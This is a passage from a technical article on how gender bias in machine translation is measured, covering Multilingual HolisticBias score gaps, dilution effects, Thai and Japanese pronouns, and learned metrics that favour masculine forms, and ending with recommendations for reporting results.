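- *s* is the share of sentences whose masculine and feminine references differ,
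- *d* is the average number of points that a wrong gender costs in these sentences,
- *m* and *f* are the shares of these sentences that the system translates with masculine and feminine forms.

Only *m* − *f* describes the system's preference. The grammar of the language and the translators' decisions determine *s*, while *d* depends on the grammar and on how good the rest of the translation is. Two systems that translate equally well into the same language have the same *s* and a similar *d*, so the one with the larger gap probably has the stronger preference. All the terms can differ between two languages.

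### Dilution by identical references

Under the fallback rule, a sentence without gendered translations has the same reference in both sets and adds nothing to the gap. The more such sentences a language has, the more they shrink its gap. Among the languages with about as many feminine as masculine translations, the number of sentences with a masculine translation ranges from 106 of 325 in Russian to 225 in Spanish. Arabic, Latvian and Urdu have over 300 masculine translations, but many of these have no feminine counterpart.

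The difference between Russian and Spanish probably comes from the plural. Russian adjectives have a single plural form for men and women, so most sentences about friends or children need only one translation. That leaves the 118 sentences that begin "I'm". Spanish marks gender in the plural too, as in *amigos* and *amigas*.

Suppose a system writes masculine forms in 90% of the gendered sentences and feminine forms in 10%, and a wrong gender costs 20 points. These are invented numbers, but they show the size of the effect:

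$$\text{Russian: } \frac{106}{325}\times 20\times 0.8 = 5.2 \qquad \text{Spanish: } \frac{225}{325}\times 20\times 0.8 = 11.1$$

Dividing a gap by *s* roughly undoes the dilution. Costa-jussà and colleagues give exact gaps from English for only three languages, and the developers of SeamlessM4T give chrF gaps for the same three:

| Target language | Masculine translations | NLLB-200 gap (spBLEU) | Divided by *s* | SeamlessM4T gap (chrF) | Divided by *s* |
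|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 225 | 23.0 | 33.2 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Slovak | 156 | 17.6 | 36.7 | 10.1 | 21.0 |
| Catalan | 224 | 16.5 | 23.9 | 10.3 | 14.9 |

NLLB-200 has its largest gap in Spanish before the correction and in Slovak after it. SeamlessM4T's uncorrected gap appears the same in all three languages, but in the sentences that can show gender, its Slovak gap is about 40% larger than its Catalan gap. The corrected figures are approximate because neither score is a plain average over sentences. Tan and colleagues avoid the dilution in their successor dataset by testing gender only on English sentences that have both a masculine and a feminine translation.

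Even the corrected figures don't isolate the system's preference, because a wrong gender lowers an overlap score more in languages where gender changes more words. For example, *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025), a survey of 106 studies, discusses the pair "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot", which differ in one word out of four. The French versions, *Les femmes sont bavardes* and *Les hommes sont bavards*, differ in two out of four.

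Translation quality also affects the gap, because a poor translation matches fewer words in the reference and its score has less room to fall. For the ten descriptions that NLLB-200 translated worst, such as "barrel-chested", the average gap was 2.9 points. For the ten it translated best, such as "55-year-old", it was 6.8. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that the preference for the masculine, as a percentage, was almost the same in both groups (15.4% and 16.2%). A language that a system translates badly can have a small gap in points for the same reason. Relative differences, which SeamlessM4T's developers also report, reduce this problem but not the dilution.

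The 325 sentences do not seem typical of Russian text, which weakens the argument that the diluted figure is fair because Russian readers see fewer sentences in which the system has to choose a gender. Russian verbs show the speaker's gender in the past tense, and almost none of these sentences would need a past-tense verb. In a diary or a witness statement, nearly every sentence with "I" might have a masculine and a feminine version.

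### Forty languages instead of 25

The average gap of 7.9 points covers 25 of the dataset's 50 languages. Costa-jussà and colleagues left out ten languages with fewer than a hundred masculine translations and the fifteen with only generic translations. They explain that these fifteen have no masculine and feminine inflections in the three sentence patterns.

For the fifteen generic languages, the gap from English would be exactly zero. If the researchers had included these languages, the average would have been

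$$\frac{25\times 7.9 + 15\times 0}{40} = 4.9$$

The average falls by more than a third even though the model's output is the same. Adding enough languages of this type could bring the average as close to zero as one liked. Average gaps from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies cover the same languages.

Excluding the fifteen was a sensible decision. Excluding Thai too, with its gap close to zero, would have raised the average to about 8.2.

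The minimum of one hundred masculine translations excludes Polish and Hindi from the average, although both have grammatical gender. A slightly higher minimum would also have excluded Russian, which had 106. A Polish man says *Jestem alkoholikiem* ("I'm an alcoholic") and a Polish woman *Jestem alkoholiczką*, so a system can easily choose the wrong form, but the average doesn't measure how NLLB-200 treats women in Polish.

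*Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* was stricter and used only nine languages from the dataset, all with grammatical gender. It also labels a Georgian translation "neutral", while Costa-jussà and colleagues list Georgian among the languages with only generic translations. The label doesn't affect the gap, because the same sentence would go into both sets.

### Japanese and Vietnamese

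Two of the fifteen generic languages, Japanese and Vietnamese, can show a speaker's gender in the word for "I". *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's use of Japanese pronouns, describes *watashi* as the most common "I", which people of all genders use in public, and *atashi* as the most feminine form. Men also use *boku* and the more masculine *ore*. A man could therefore say "I'm an alcoholic" as *Boku wa arukōru izonshō desu*, while a speaker of any gender could use *Watashi wa arukōru izonshō desu*.

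Vietnamese speakers often use kinship terms for "I" and "you". When talking to someone younger, a man may call himself *anh* ("older brother") and a woman may call herself *chị* ("older sister"). Either can also use the neutral *tôi*.

| | Thai | Japanese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" for a man | *phom* | *boku*, *ore* | *anh*, to someone younger |
| "I" for a woman | *dichan* | *atashi* | *chị*, to someone younger |
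| "I" for anyone | *chan*, *rao* | *watashi* | *tôi* |
| Masculine translations in the dataset | 238 | 0 | 0 |
| Part of the comparison? | yes | no | no |

Linguists disagree about whether separate male and female words for "I" count as a gender distinction. Siewierska, in *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, a chapter of the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, finds no gender in the personal pronouns of 254 out of 378 languages. Only 20 distinguish gender in words for "I", "we" or "you". Japanese is not among them, because Siewierska recognizes gender only in its third-person pronouns. But Grambank's *Feature GB197*, an entry in a database of grammatical features, counts Thai as having separate male and female words for "I", based on *phom*, *chan* and *dichan*. By that standard, the Japanese words *boku* and *atashi* seem to qualify too.

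This disagreement matters little for translation, because a reader who sees *boku* will usually imagine a man, whether or not a linguist calls the word a masculine pronoun.

Existing translations show that this happens when the English doesn't state a gender. Seaborn and Kim (2023), in *"I'm" Lost in Translation*, analysed English and Japanese sentence pairs from Tatoeba, a collection of translations by volunteers. One pair matches "The last person I told my idea to thought I was nuts" with a Japanese sentence that uses *boku*. Where the English contained only pronouns that don't show gender, such as "I" and "you", the Japanese sentences were distributed as follows:

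| Pronouns in the Japanese sentence | Sentence pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73,328 | 56.5% |
| only neutral | 42,657 | 32.9% |
| only masculine | 11,220 | 8.7% |
| only feminine | 96 | 0.1% |
| a mixture | 2,402 | 1.9% |

The imbalance between masculine and feminine is very large, but it doesn't measure bias in translating "I". Seaborn and Kim also classified several words for "you", such as *kimi* and *omae*, as masculine, and their only feminine word for "I" was *atashi*. The volunteers translated in both directions, so the Japanese sentence may have been the original in many pairs. Still, a system trained on such pairs could learn to translate "I" as *boku*, and Multilingual HolisticBias would give that system a Japanese gap of zero.

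The Japanese and Vietnamese translators wrote only generic versions, as instructed. The Thai translators had the same instructions but also wrote masculine versions. In Vietnamese, the masculine pronoun *anh* would be an especially poor choice without context, because it assumes a younger listener and can also mean "you".

If Costa-jussà and colleagues had written only generic sentences, they would have excluded Thai and found a lower feminine score in every language. If the Japanese translators had used *boku* in a masculine set and *watashi* in a generic one, Japanese would probably have been part of the comparison, since most of the English sentences contain "I". Japanese might then have been a second exception. Its gap would probably have been small in any case, because Japanese sentences often have no pronoun.

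### Tests that include only gendered languages

Other researchers avoid zero gaps by choosing languages in which a translator has to mark gender. Stanovsky and colleagues chose Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Arabic and German as the target languages for their test, WinoMT, because all eight have grammatical gender and existing software could analyse their word forms accurately. FBK's *MuST-SHE*, a set of excerpts from TED talks, covers only French, Italian and Spanish. Every example contains at least one neutral English word that needs a masculine or feminine translation.

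WinoMT could not simply be extended to Finnish, because the Finnish word for "doctor" has no gender for its program to identify. Even in its eight languages, some words caused difficulties. In Hebrew, for example, the male and female words for "baker" are normally spelled the same.

Stanovsky and colleagues found bias in every language they tested, but we can't infer from this how common it is across the world's languages, because over half of the languages in Corbett's sample would not have qualified for WinoMT.

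*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* adapts WinoMT to Basque, which uses the same pronouns for "he" and "she". Many of WinoMT's 3,888 English sentences differ only in those pronouns, so only 1,827 remained after the researchers translated them into Basque and removed duplicates. They therefore reversed the test and measured whether systems choose masculine or feminine forms when translating from Basque into Spanish and French.

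Stereotype tests have the same difficulty. Steinborn, Dufter and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Approach and Dataset for Probing Gender Stereotypes* that "He is a pilot" and "She is a pilot" typically become the same sentence in Indonesian. They replaced the pronouns with men's and women's names. According to Gamboa and colleagues, some other researchers deleted sentences with neutral pronouns, which shrinks the test in languages whose pronouns don't mark gender.

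Bias research in general covers languages unevenly. Gamboa and colleagues counted 376 tests that each covered a single language other than English, in papers published through 2024. Of these, 64% were in Indo-European languages, many of which have grammatical gender. They found no tests in Hausa or Javanese, although both are among the 35 most widely spoken languages.

### Three meanings of "no gap"

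A statement that a language "shows no gap" can mean that a test found none, that the references made one impossible, or that nobody measured it. For translation from English in Multilingual HolisticBias, the languages divide as follows:

| Meaning | Languages |
|---|---|
| No gap: the references show different genders, and the output scores equally against both | none exactly; Czech comes closest |
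| No gap possible: both sets contain the same references | Cantonese, Chinese, Estonian, Finnish, Georgian, Hungarian, Indonesian, Irish, Japanese, Mongolian, Persian, Swahili, Turkish, Uzbek, Vietnamese |
| Not measured: too few masculine translations | Assamese, Bengali, Central Kurdish, Eastern Panjabi, Ganda, Hindi, Kyrgyz, Maltese, Polish, Welsh |

Only the first row would be evidence that a system has no overall preference, and even then opposite stereotypes could be cancelling out. A gap is possible in Thai, but the difference between masculine and feminine wording belongs under "not measured" because the "feminine" references are generic.

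The second row describes the references, not the languages themselves. Irish has masculine and feminine nouns, but none of the translators' sentences needed two versions. New references written with *boku* and *atashi* or *anh* and *chị* could move Japanese and Vietnamese out of this row.

Whether a gap can be measured for Basque, which is not in the dataset, depends on the test. WinoMT can't measure one for translation into Basque, but *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* also includes a test that can. The researchers wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish sentences about people, partly by changing names, with a Basque reference for each version. In all fifteen systems, including GPT-5, the scores for the two versions differed by less than half a point in chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words. The measured gap is therefore small, though it concerns gender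 robustness and not overgeneralization.

### Can a language without gender contain the error?

These zeros can be correct, because some languages have no way to make the error. The Finnish sentence *Olen alkoholisti* ("I am an alcoholic") doesn't mark the speaker's gender, so it can't misrepresent a woman as a man, and zero is the correct result for it. An average that includes the zeros is the better choice for measuring how often translations of these 325 sentences misrepresent women across forty languages.

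The argument holds for readers of those sentences, but it doesn't work as a defence of the system. Every system gets a zero in Finnish, including one that writes the masculine in every Spanish sentence. So the zero can't distinguish a system with a strong preference from one with none, and it is no reason to expect fair results in other sentences.

The error is possible with at least some words in most languages. Basque has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns, but it has *maisu* for a male schoolteacher and *andereño* for a female one. A system that always translates "schoolteacher" as *maisu* would overgeneralize in Basque just as it might in Spanish. Steinborn and colleagues replaced pronouns with names and found systematic gender bias in multilingual models outside English too, using data that included Finnish, Indonesian and Thai.

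The absence of grammatical gender also doesn't reliably make a model treat men and women more alike. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) compared the adjectives that models used in stories about male and female characters. With Llama-3.1-8B, the adjectives differed more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. With Qwen-3-8B, they differed by a similar amount in both groups of languages. A grammatical explanation, like the one Zhou and Lu give for Thai, should hold for more than one model.

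The preference can also reappear when the same system translates in the other direction. In the Basque version of WinoMT, the word for "housekeeper" shows no gender, and 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country are women. Across the systems in the study, roughly 85% of the Spanish translations used masculine forms, about 24 times the 3.5% share of men in the occupation.

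## Which references give a fair comparison?

A fair comparison needs sentences with both a real masculine and a real feminine translation, and a separate count of output that shows neither gender. In Spanish, good references can provide most of this. In Thai, many natural translations of "I'm an alcoholic" don't show the speaker's gender or show it only in a particle, so someone also has to classify the output as masculine, feminine or neither.

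### Keeping only sentences with both forms

The Spanish translation of "I am a wealthy person" is *Soy una persona rica*, because *persona* is grammatically feminine whoever it describes. The sentence has no masculine version, so a system that translates it correctly can appear to favour the feminine. Tan and colleagues designed Massive Multilingual HolisticBias partly to remove such cases.

To build the dataset, Tan and colleagues had linguists translate 28 sentence patterns and 514 descriptions separately, then used a program to combine them with translated nouns. They kept 12,628 (17%) of the 75,719 English evaluation sentences for measuring gender bias. These sentences contain nouns such as "veteran" and "kid", and all have both a masculine and a feminine translation.

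On the third of the evaluation data that Tan and colleagues report, NLLB-200 scored an average of 12.24 chrF points higher against masculine references than against feminine ones in French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. On the older dataset, the scores in *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* give an average gap of 8.0 points for French, Italian and Spanish. Removing sentences with only one form probably explains part of the increase, although the new sentences also differ in other ways. Tan and colleagues kept masculine plurals that can also refer to mixed groups, so one old problem remains.

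This approach leaves some languages out of the analysis. Indonesian and Vietnamese have only generic nouns in the dataset, so no gap can be calculated for them. Hindi is also missing from the gender results, although it has grammatical gender, and Tan and colleagues don't explain why.

Here, a sentence is "generic" if its grammar doesn't mark gender, even if its words reveal the person's gender. The Vietnamese translation of "I love being a rich man", *tôi thích được là đàn ông giàu*, contains the word for "man" (*đàn ông*), but it counts as generic because Vietnamese nouns have no grammatical gender.

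Tan and colleagues list sentences for 26 languages, not including Thai. They mention Thai only as a difficult case, because combining the parts duplicated the classifiers (words Thai uses when counting nouns) in some plural sentences. But their instructions would suit Thai well, because they tell linguists to write a separate version for each option if a language has several words for "I" or "you". Thai could then have separate versions with *phom*, *dichan* and *chan*.

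Even with these versions, the rule would exclude much of the dataset. Only 17 of the 28 patterns contain "I", and 8 of those describe somebody else, as in "I like deaf veterans". In these, *phom* or *dichan* would show the speaker's gender but not the veterans'. Tan and colleagues keep the sentences that have both forms across languages, so treating Thai as one of the gendered languages could also shrink the test for Spanish.

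### Scoring against both references at once

If a program accepts either reference, *Soy un alcohólico* and *Soy una alcohólica* can both get full marks. That is fair to the system, since the English allows both, but a system that always writes the masculine then gets the same score as one that always writes the feminine.

The combined score can even reward a mixture of genders. Suppose a system translates "I have friends who are homemakers" as *Tengo amigos que son amas de casa*, with a masculine word for "friends" and a feminine one for "homemakers". Every word, word pair and three-word run in it occurs in one of the two references. Of its four-word runs, only *amigos que son amas* occurs in neither, so three of four match. The BLEU score is

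$$100\times\left(1\times 1\times 1\times\frac{3}{4}\right)^{1/4} = 93$$

The combined score is more useful next to the separate ones. *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* reports all three, in spBLEU, as averages over nine languages with grammatical gender:

| Output | Masculine references | Feminine references | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, single translation | 40.07 | 28.67 | 40.41 |
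| LLaMA-2, masculine version | 41.63 | 30.12 | 42.08 |
| LLaMA-2, feminine version | 31.84 | 39.55 | 43.37 |

Adding the feminine references raises NLLB-200's masculine score by only 0.3 points. Costa-jussà and colleagues also found a small improvement across their larger group of languages. So NLLB-200 rarely wrote feminine forms that the masculine references lacked. For LLaMA-2's feminine version, adding the masculine references raises the score by 3.8 points, which suggests that a fair number of masculine forms remained even though the prompt asked for feminine ones.

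In Spanish, NLLB-200's score fell from 67.5 to 66.9 when the feminine references were added. An extra reference can't remove matches, so the likely cause is the brevity penalty, which depends on the length of the closest reference. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore weak evidence about gender.

Two references are too few for Thai. If they contain *phom* and *dichan*, an output with *chan* loses points against both, even though it adds less to the meaning of the English than either of them. A fair quality score would need a third reference with a generic pronoun and preferably a fourth with no pronoun. These references would measure how well a system translates, but its choice of gender would need a separate measure.

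### Correct and gender-swapped references

An overlap score counts every word in the sentence, so one gendered word is only a small part of it. Cabrera and Niehues (2023), in *Gender Lost In Translation*, counted only the gendered words. They used 278 sentences from MuST-SHE, a collection of TED talks, to test translation in both directions between French and Italian by models trained without any French–Italian pairs. The source sentence always shows the person's gender, so only one gender is correct in the translation.

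Each sentence has a correct reference and a copy in which the gendered words have the opposite gender. Let *C* be the number of gendered words that the output shares with the correct reference, *W* the number it shares with the swapped one, and *N* the number of cases in which it matches neither. The accuracy is

$$\gamma = \frac{C}{C+W}\times\frac{C+W}{C+W+N} = \frac{C}{C+W+N}$$

The first factor is how often the system chose the right gender in the words the program could match to a reference, and the second is the share of words it could match. In one example, a woman says that she felt alienated, intimidated and judged. The correct French words are *isolée*, *intimidée* and *jugée*, but the system wrote *isolée*, *intimidé* and *condamnée*. The first word is correct, the second has the wrong gender, and the third ("condemned") matches neither reference, although it is correctly feminine.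 The accuracy is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

Cabrera and Niehues compare the accuracies for feminine and masculine words with a second formula:

$$\delta = 1-\frac{\min(\gamma_F,\gamma_M)}{\max(\gamma_F,\gamma_M)}$$

When their models translated words about the speaker through English, accuracy was 19.2% for feminine words and 48.7% for masculine ones, a *δ* of 0.61. Translating through Spanish, which can mark the speaker's gender, reduced *δ* to 0.36. Because *δ* is never negative, readers need the two accuracies to see which gender the models translated less accurately.

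MuST-SHE's scoring program reports the two factors separately, with the second labelled coverage. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) used it in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* to test SeamlessM4T on English speech in which only the voice gives a clue to the speaker's gender. Coverage was about 62%. Among the covered words, SeamlessM4T got the gender right 90.3% of the time for speakers who use "he" and 14.3% of the time for speakers who use "she", averaged over Spanish, French and Italian. These two figures show its preference for masculine forms far more clearly than a gap of a few chrF points does.

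The same experiment makes it less likely that SeamlessM4T avoided *phom* because the synthetic voice sounded female, which is one possible explanation of the Thai exception. Fucci and colleagues found almost no information about the speaker's gender in the speech representation that reaches the model's translation component. A classifier trained to recover the gender from that representation scored 54, while random guessing would score about 50.

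MT-GenEval, a dataset by Currey and colleagues, offers similar pairs for eight languages with grammatical gender, from Spanish to Hindi. In one subset, the English sentence contains a clue such as "her". In another, the clue is in the preceding sentence, so leaving that sentence out makes the gender ambiguous. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, used the ambiguous version to test the translation model TowerInstruct. They checked which outputs contained words found only in the masculine reference or only in the feminine one, and the masculine was ahead by 45.7 points. With COMET-22, a learned metric, the same output scored 88.5 against masculine references and 86.7 against feminine ones, so the two looked nearly equal.

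In Thai, this approach would treat *phom* and *dichan* as the swapped pair and miss most of the output. Suppose a system writes *phom* in 9% of its translations, *dichan* in 1% and a generic pronoun in the rest. The masculine share of the gendered pronouns is 90%, which looks like a strong bias, but only 10% of the translations contain one. Reporting either number without the other would mislead the reader.

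### Asking for a masculine and a feminine version

Another solution is to ask for both masculine and feminine translations instead of guessing which gender the system will use. In Catalan, LLaMA-2's feminine version scored 58.56 spBLEU against feminine references, while NLLB-200's single output scored 28.14. This comparison between the models is unfair because only LLaMA-2 was asked for feminine forms. LLaMA-2's single translation scored only 31.08, so almost all of the improvement came from asking for both genders.

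The published version of *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* adds GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each score below compares a version with references of the same gender:

| Target language | LLaMA-2, masculine | LLaMA-2, feminine | GPT-4o, masculine | GPT-4o, feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 53.36 | 58.56 | 58.44 | 60.63 |
| German | 22.04 | 16.88 | 35.93 | 36.89 |
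| Slovenian | 37.07 | 27.98 | 38.55 | 35.42 |
| Average of nine languages | 41.53 | 39.55 | 43.46 | 44.93 |

GPT-4o's feminine version scored higher than its masculine one in every language except Slovenian, so a model that can write about women may still choose the masculine when nobody specifies a gender.

Some feminine versions also contained new errors. For "I have friends who are Hispanic people", one of them read *Tengo amigos que son personas hispanos*. It keeps the masculine *amigos* and gives the feminine noun *personas* a masculine adjective.

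On FLORES, a set of ordinary sentences that mostly have little gender ambiguity, LLaMA-2's feminine translations scored 1.4 points lower on average than its masculine ones. The two should have been nearly identical, so asking for a gender can slightly worsen translations of sentences that don't need one specified.

When the source already shows the gender, repeating it in the prompt can improve the translation. In *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) had models translate sentences in which a pronoun reveals a person's gender, such as whether a carpenter is a woman. When Qwen 2.5 72B translated into Portuguese, adding the correct label, "(female)" or "(male)", after the noun raised the score on a learned metric that works without references from 83.3 to 84.6, and the wrong label lowered it to 82.3. Because such metrics may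 be biased, Tran and colleagues also had another language model compare the translations, which ranked those made with the correct labels higher.

A Thai test of this kind would need to accept several answers. A system asked for a woman's version of "I'm an alcoholic" might write *dichan*, or *chan* with the particle *kha*, and both would show that the speaker is a woman. If it writes plain *chan* for the woman and *phom* for the man, the two versions differ, but only the man's shows the speaker's gender. The test should therefore measure how often each version identifies the speaker as requested. The prompt should also state the situation, because a woman talking to a friend would be unlikely to say *dichan*.

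### Neutral translations as a third category

All these designs treat a neutral translation as a missing value or a mismatch. Costa-jussà and colleagues left comparisons with their neutral and generic translations for later work, so in their test they used these translations only to fill gaps in the other two sets.

Counting gender in the output allows for a third category besides masculine and feminine. *ConGA* (2026) sets out guidelines for marking gendered words in an English text and its translations, then checks how each ambiguous case was translated. In its Italian test, the English text had 356 masculine tags, while TowerLLM's translation had 544 and mBART's had 570. Some of the extra tags may come from Italian showing gender on more words, but an increase of more than half is consistent with the systems adding men where the English doesn't mention any.

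*ConGA* measures precision, the share of gendered forms in the output that are correct, and recall, the share of gendered forms in the source that the output preserves. A system that always writes *chan* in Thai never adds a gender, but its recall would be zero because it loses the gender of every woman who says *Soy una alcohólica* in a Spanish source.

Other datasets contain deliberately neutral references. mGeNTE has professional translations of English sentences into Italian, Spanish and German, with a gendered and a neutral version of each. Neutral wording in these languages often requires rephrasing the sentence, so the neutral version can share few words with the usual translation.

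Overlap scores don't measure inclusive wording well. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) found that inclusive wording in translations involving Polish was only weakly associated with BLEU. A language model's ratings of inclusivity agreed moderately with human judges' ratings (correlation 0.52). Such ratings can help sort a large set of translations, but they can't yet replace human judges.

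Neutral translation is also much easier in Thai than in Polish or Italian. A system translating into Thai can use the ordinary word *chan* or leave out the pronoun, while one translating into Italian may have to restructure the sentence. If 60% of the output is neutral in Thai and 10% in Italian, most of the difference comes from the languages. The same gap would show a difference between the systems if both translated into Thai.

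### Do learned metrics favour masculine forms?

Learned metrics may not solve this problem, even though they can detect when two differently worded translations mean the same. Zaranis and colleagues tested 11 metrics that score a translation without a reference, and most gave higher scores to masculine forms. Seven of the metrics were specialized neural networks, and four were general language models with a scoring prompt.

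They used human translations that differed only in gendered words. If the English doesn't state a gender, a fair metric should give both versions the same score:

$$\frac{\text{score of the feminine version}}{\text{score of the masculine version}} = 1$$

For nearly all metrics and languages, the ratio was significantly below 1. The differences were small, but they can matter when a developer uses the metric to select training data. With CometKiwi 23 XXL and a threshold of 0.8, the developer would keep 75% of the masculine Italian translations but only 63% of the feminine ones, although both translate the same sentences. The selected training data would therefore contain fewer mentions of women.

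Neutral translations also scored significantly lower than gendered ones on mGeNTE's ambiguous sentences, under every metric except the two MetricX models and Mistral 7B. Zaranis and colleagues argue that the neutral version should score at least as high, because it adds nothing that isn't in the English.

They also tested sentences in which the English makes the gender clear, and counted an error whenever a metric failed to give the correct version the higher score:

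| Metric | Errors, all sentences | Errors for women divided by errors for men |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 |

Mistral 7B shows how a metric can look fair because it is insensitive to gender. Its average ratio in the ambiguous sentences was 0.996, almost perfect. But when the clue was in the preceding sentence, it gave the correct and incorrect versions the same score in 85% of cases. Equal scores from such a metric are no more evidence of fairness than a zero gap in Finnish.

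*FairQE* (2026) proposes a framework of several AI agents to reduce gender bias in metrics of this kind.

Zaranis and colleagues tested 11 metrics, but only on target languages with grammatical gender, and they did not test BLASER, the learned metric used for half of the Gender Equity Score. So we don't know whether any of these metrics scores *phom* higher than *dichan*, or either of them higher than *chan*. Anyone planning to use one for Thai could find out by scoring the same sentence with each pronoun. Pairs that differ only in *khrap* and *kha* would avoid the difference in formality between the pronouns.

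### Ten Thai translations

Classifying the output avoids most of these problems. The ten translations below are invented. The two columns on the right show whether each translation's word for "I" matches the one in a masculine reference, which uses *phom*, and in a "feminine" reference, which uses *chan*. Neither reference has a particle.

| English sentence | Word for "I" | Particle | Speaker | Matches *phom* | Matches *chan* |
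|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm an alcoholic" | *phom* | none | man | yes | no |
| "I'm wealthy" | *phom* | *khrap* | man | yes | no |
| "I'm a Sikh" | none | *khrap* | man | no | no |
| "I'm a person with a master's degree" | none | *khrap* | man | no | no |
| "I'm a homemaker" | *chan* | *kha* | woman | no | yes |
| "I'm widowed" | *dichan* | none | woman | no | no |
| "I'm a refugee" | *chan* | none | not stated | no | yes |
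| "I'm an orphan" | *chan* | none | not stated | no | yes |
| "I'm deaf" | *rao* | none | not stated | no | no |
| "I'm an immigrant" | none | none | not stated | no | no |

Suppose again that a wrong or missing pronoun costs 15 points. Two outputs match the masculine reference and three match the "feminine" one, so the gap is

$$15\times(0.2-0.3) = -1.5$$

By this measure, the system leans slightly towards women. But four of its translations show a male speaker and only two show a female one. The same ten outputs give quite different results depending on the method:

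| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| *phom* reference against *chan* reference | gap of −1.5 |
| *phom* reference against *dichan* reference | gap of +1.5 |
| Counting only *phom* and *dichan* | 2 male, 1 female, 7 not covered |
| Counting pronouns and particles | 4 male, 2 female, 4 not stated |

Replacing *chan* with *dichan* in the feminine references reverses the sign of the score, even though the output is unchanged. The new score still misses the homemaker, whom only the particle *kha* identifies as a woman, and the two men whom only *khrap* identifies as men.

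The classification also shows a stereotype that is not visible in the average gap. The wealthy speaker and the one with a master's degree are men, while the homemaker is a woman.

Ten sentences are far too few for a conclusion. If each of the six gendered translations were equally likely to be male or female, a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur 69% of the time. Multilingual HolisticBias has about 236 sentences with "I". In the same proportions, about 94 translations would be male and 47 female, and chance would produce such a difference only about once in ten thousand tests. That figure assumes that the sentences are independent, which is optimistic because the dataset is built from three patterns.

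A program could do most of the counting, but a simple word search would make mistakes:

- *Phom* also means "hair", and the dataset describes people as black-haired, curly-haired and dark-haired. A search for *phom* would count some of these sentences as male even if the speaker is *chan*.
- In Thai script, as in the Latin spelling, *dichan* contains *chan*. A search for the generic pronoun would therefore also find the female one. For the same reason, chrF gives an output with *dichan* some credit against a reference with *chan*.
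- *Rao* can mean "we", and a missing pronoun leaves nothing to search for.

Two Thai speakers could check a sample and record how often they agree with each other and with the program. They would also need a rule for contradictory output, such as *phom* with *kha*. Such sentences should go into a separate group, because counting them as male or female would hide an error.

### What to report

Researchers who use masculine and feminine references should first report how many of each exist in each language, excluding substitutes from the fallback rule. For Thai in Multilingual HolisticBias, that would be 238 masculine and 0 feminine. They should also report how many sentences have both, because equal totals don't guarantee that the same sentences have two versions. They should compare scores on those sentences, and report scores on the full set alongside them to show how much the identical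 references dilute the gap.

Gaps should keep their sign, which the Gender Equity Score and *δ* both discard. Even an average of signed gaps can hide differences, since gaps of +5 in one language and −5 in another average to zero. A table should therefore list each individual result with its range of uncertainty.

Finally, results should be grouped by what the target language can show in the test sentences:

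| What the translation can show | Examples | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in articles, adjectives or nouns | Spanish, Slovak | signed gap on sentences with both forms, and the share of masculine and feminine words |
| Gender in the word for "I" or in particles | Thai, Japanese | shares of male, female and unstated speakers |
| No gender in these sentences | Finnish, Turkish | "not measurable", with a separate test of translation from the language |

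The grouping depends on the sentences as well as the language. "What do you think about deaf children?" has no "I", so in Thai it belongs in the last row, even though "I'm deaf" belongs in the second. It is fairer to average within one row, where the measurements are similar, because an average over all three would again mix real zeros with results from tests that could not have detected any bias.
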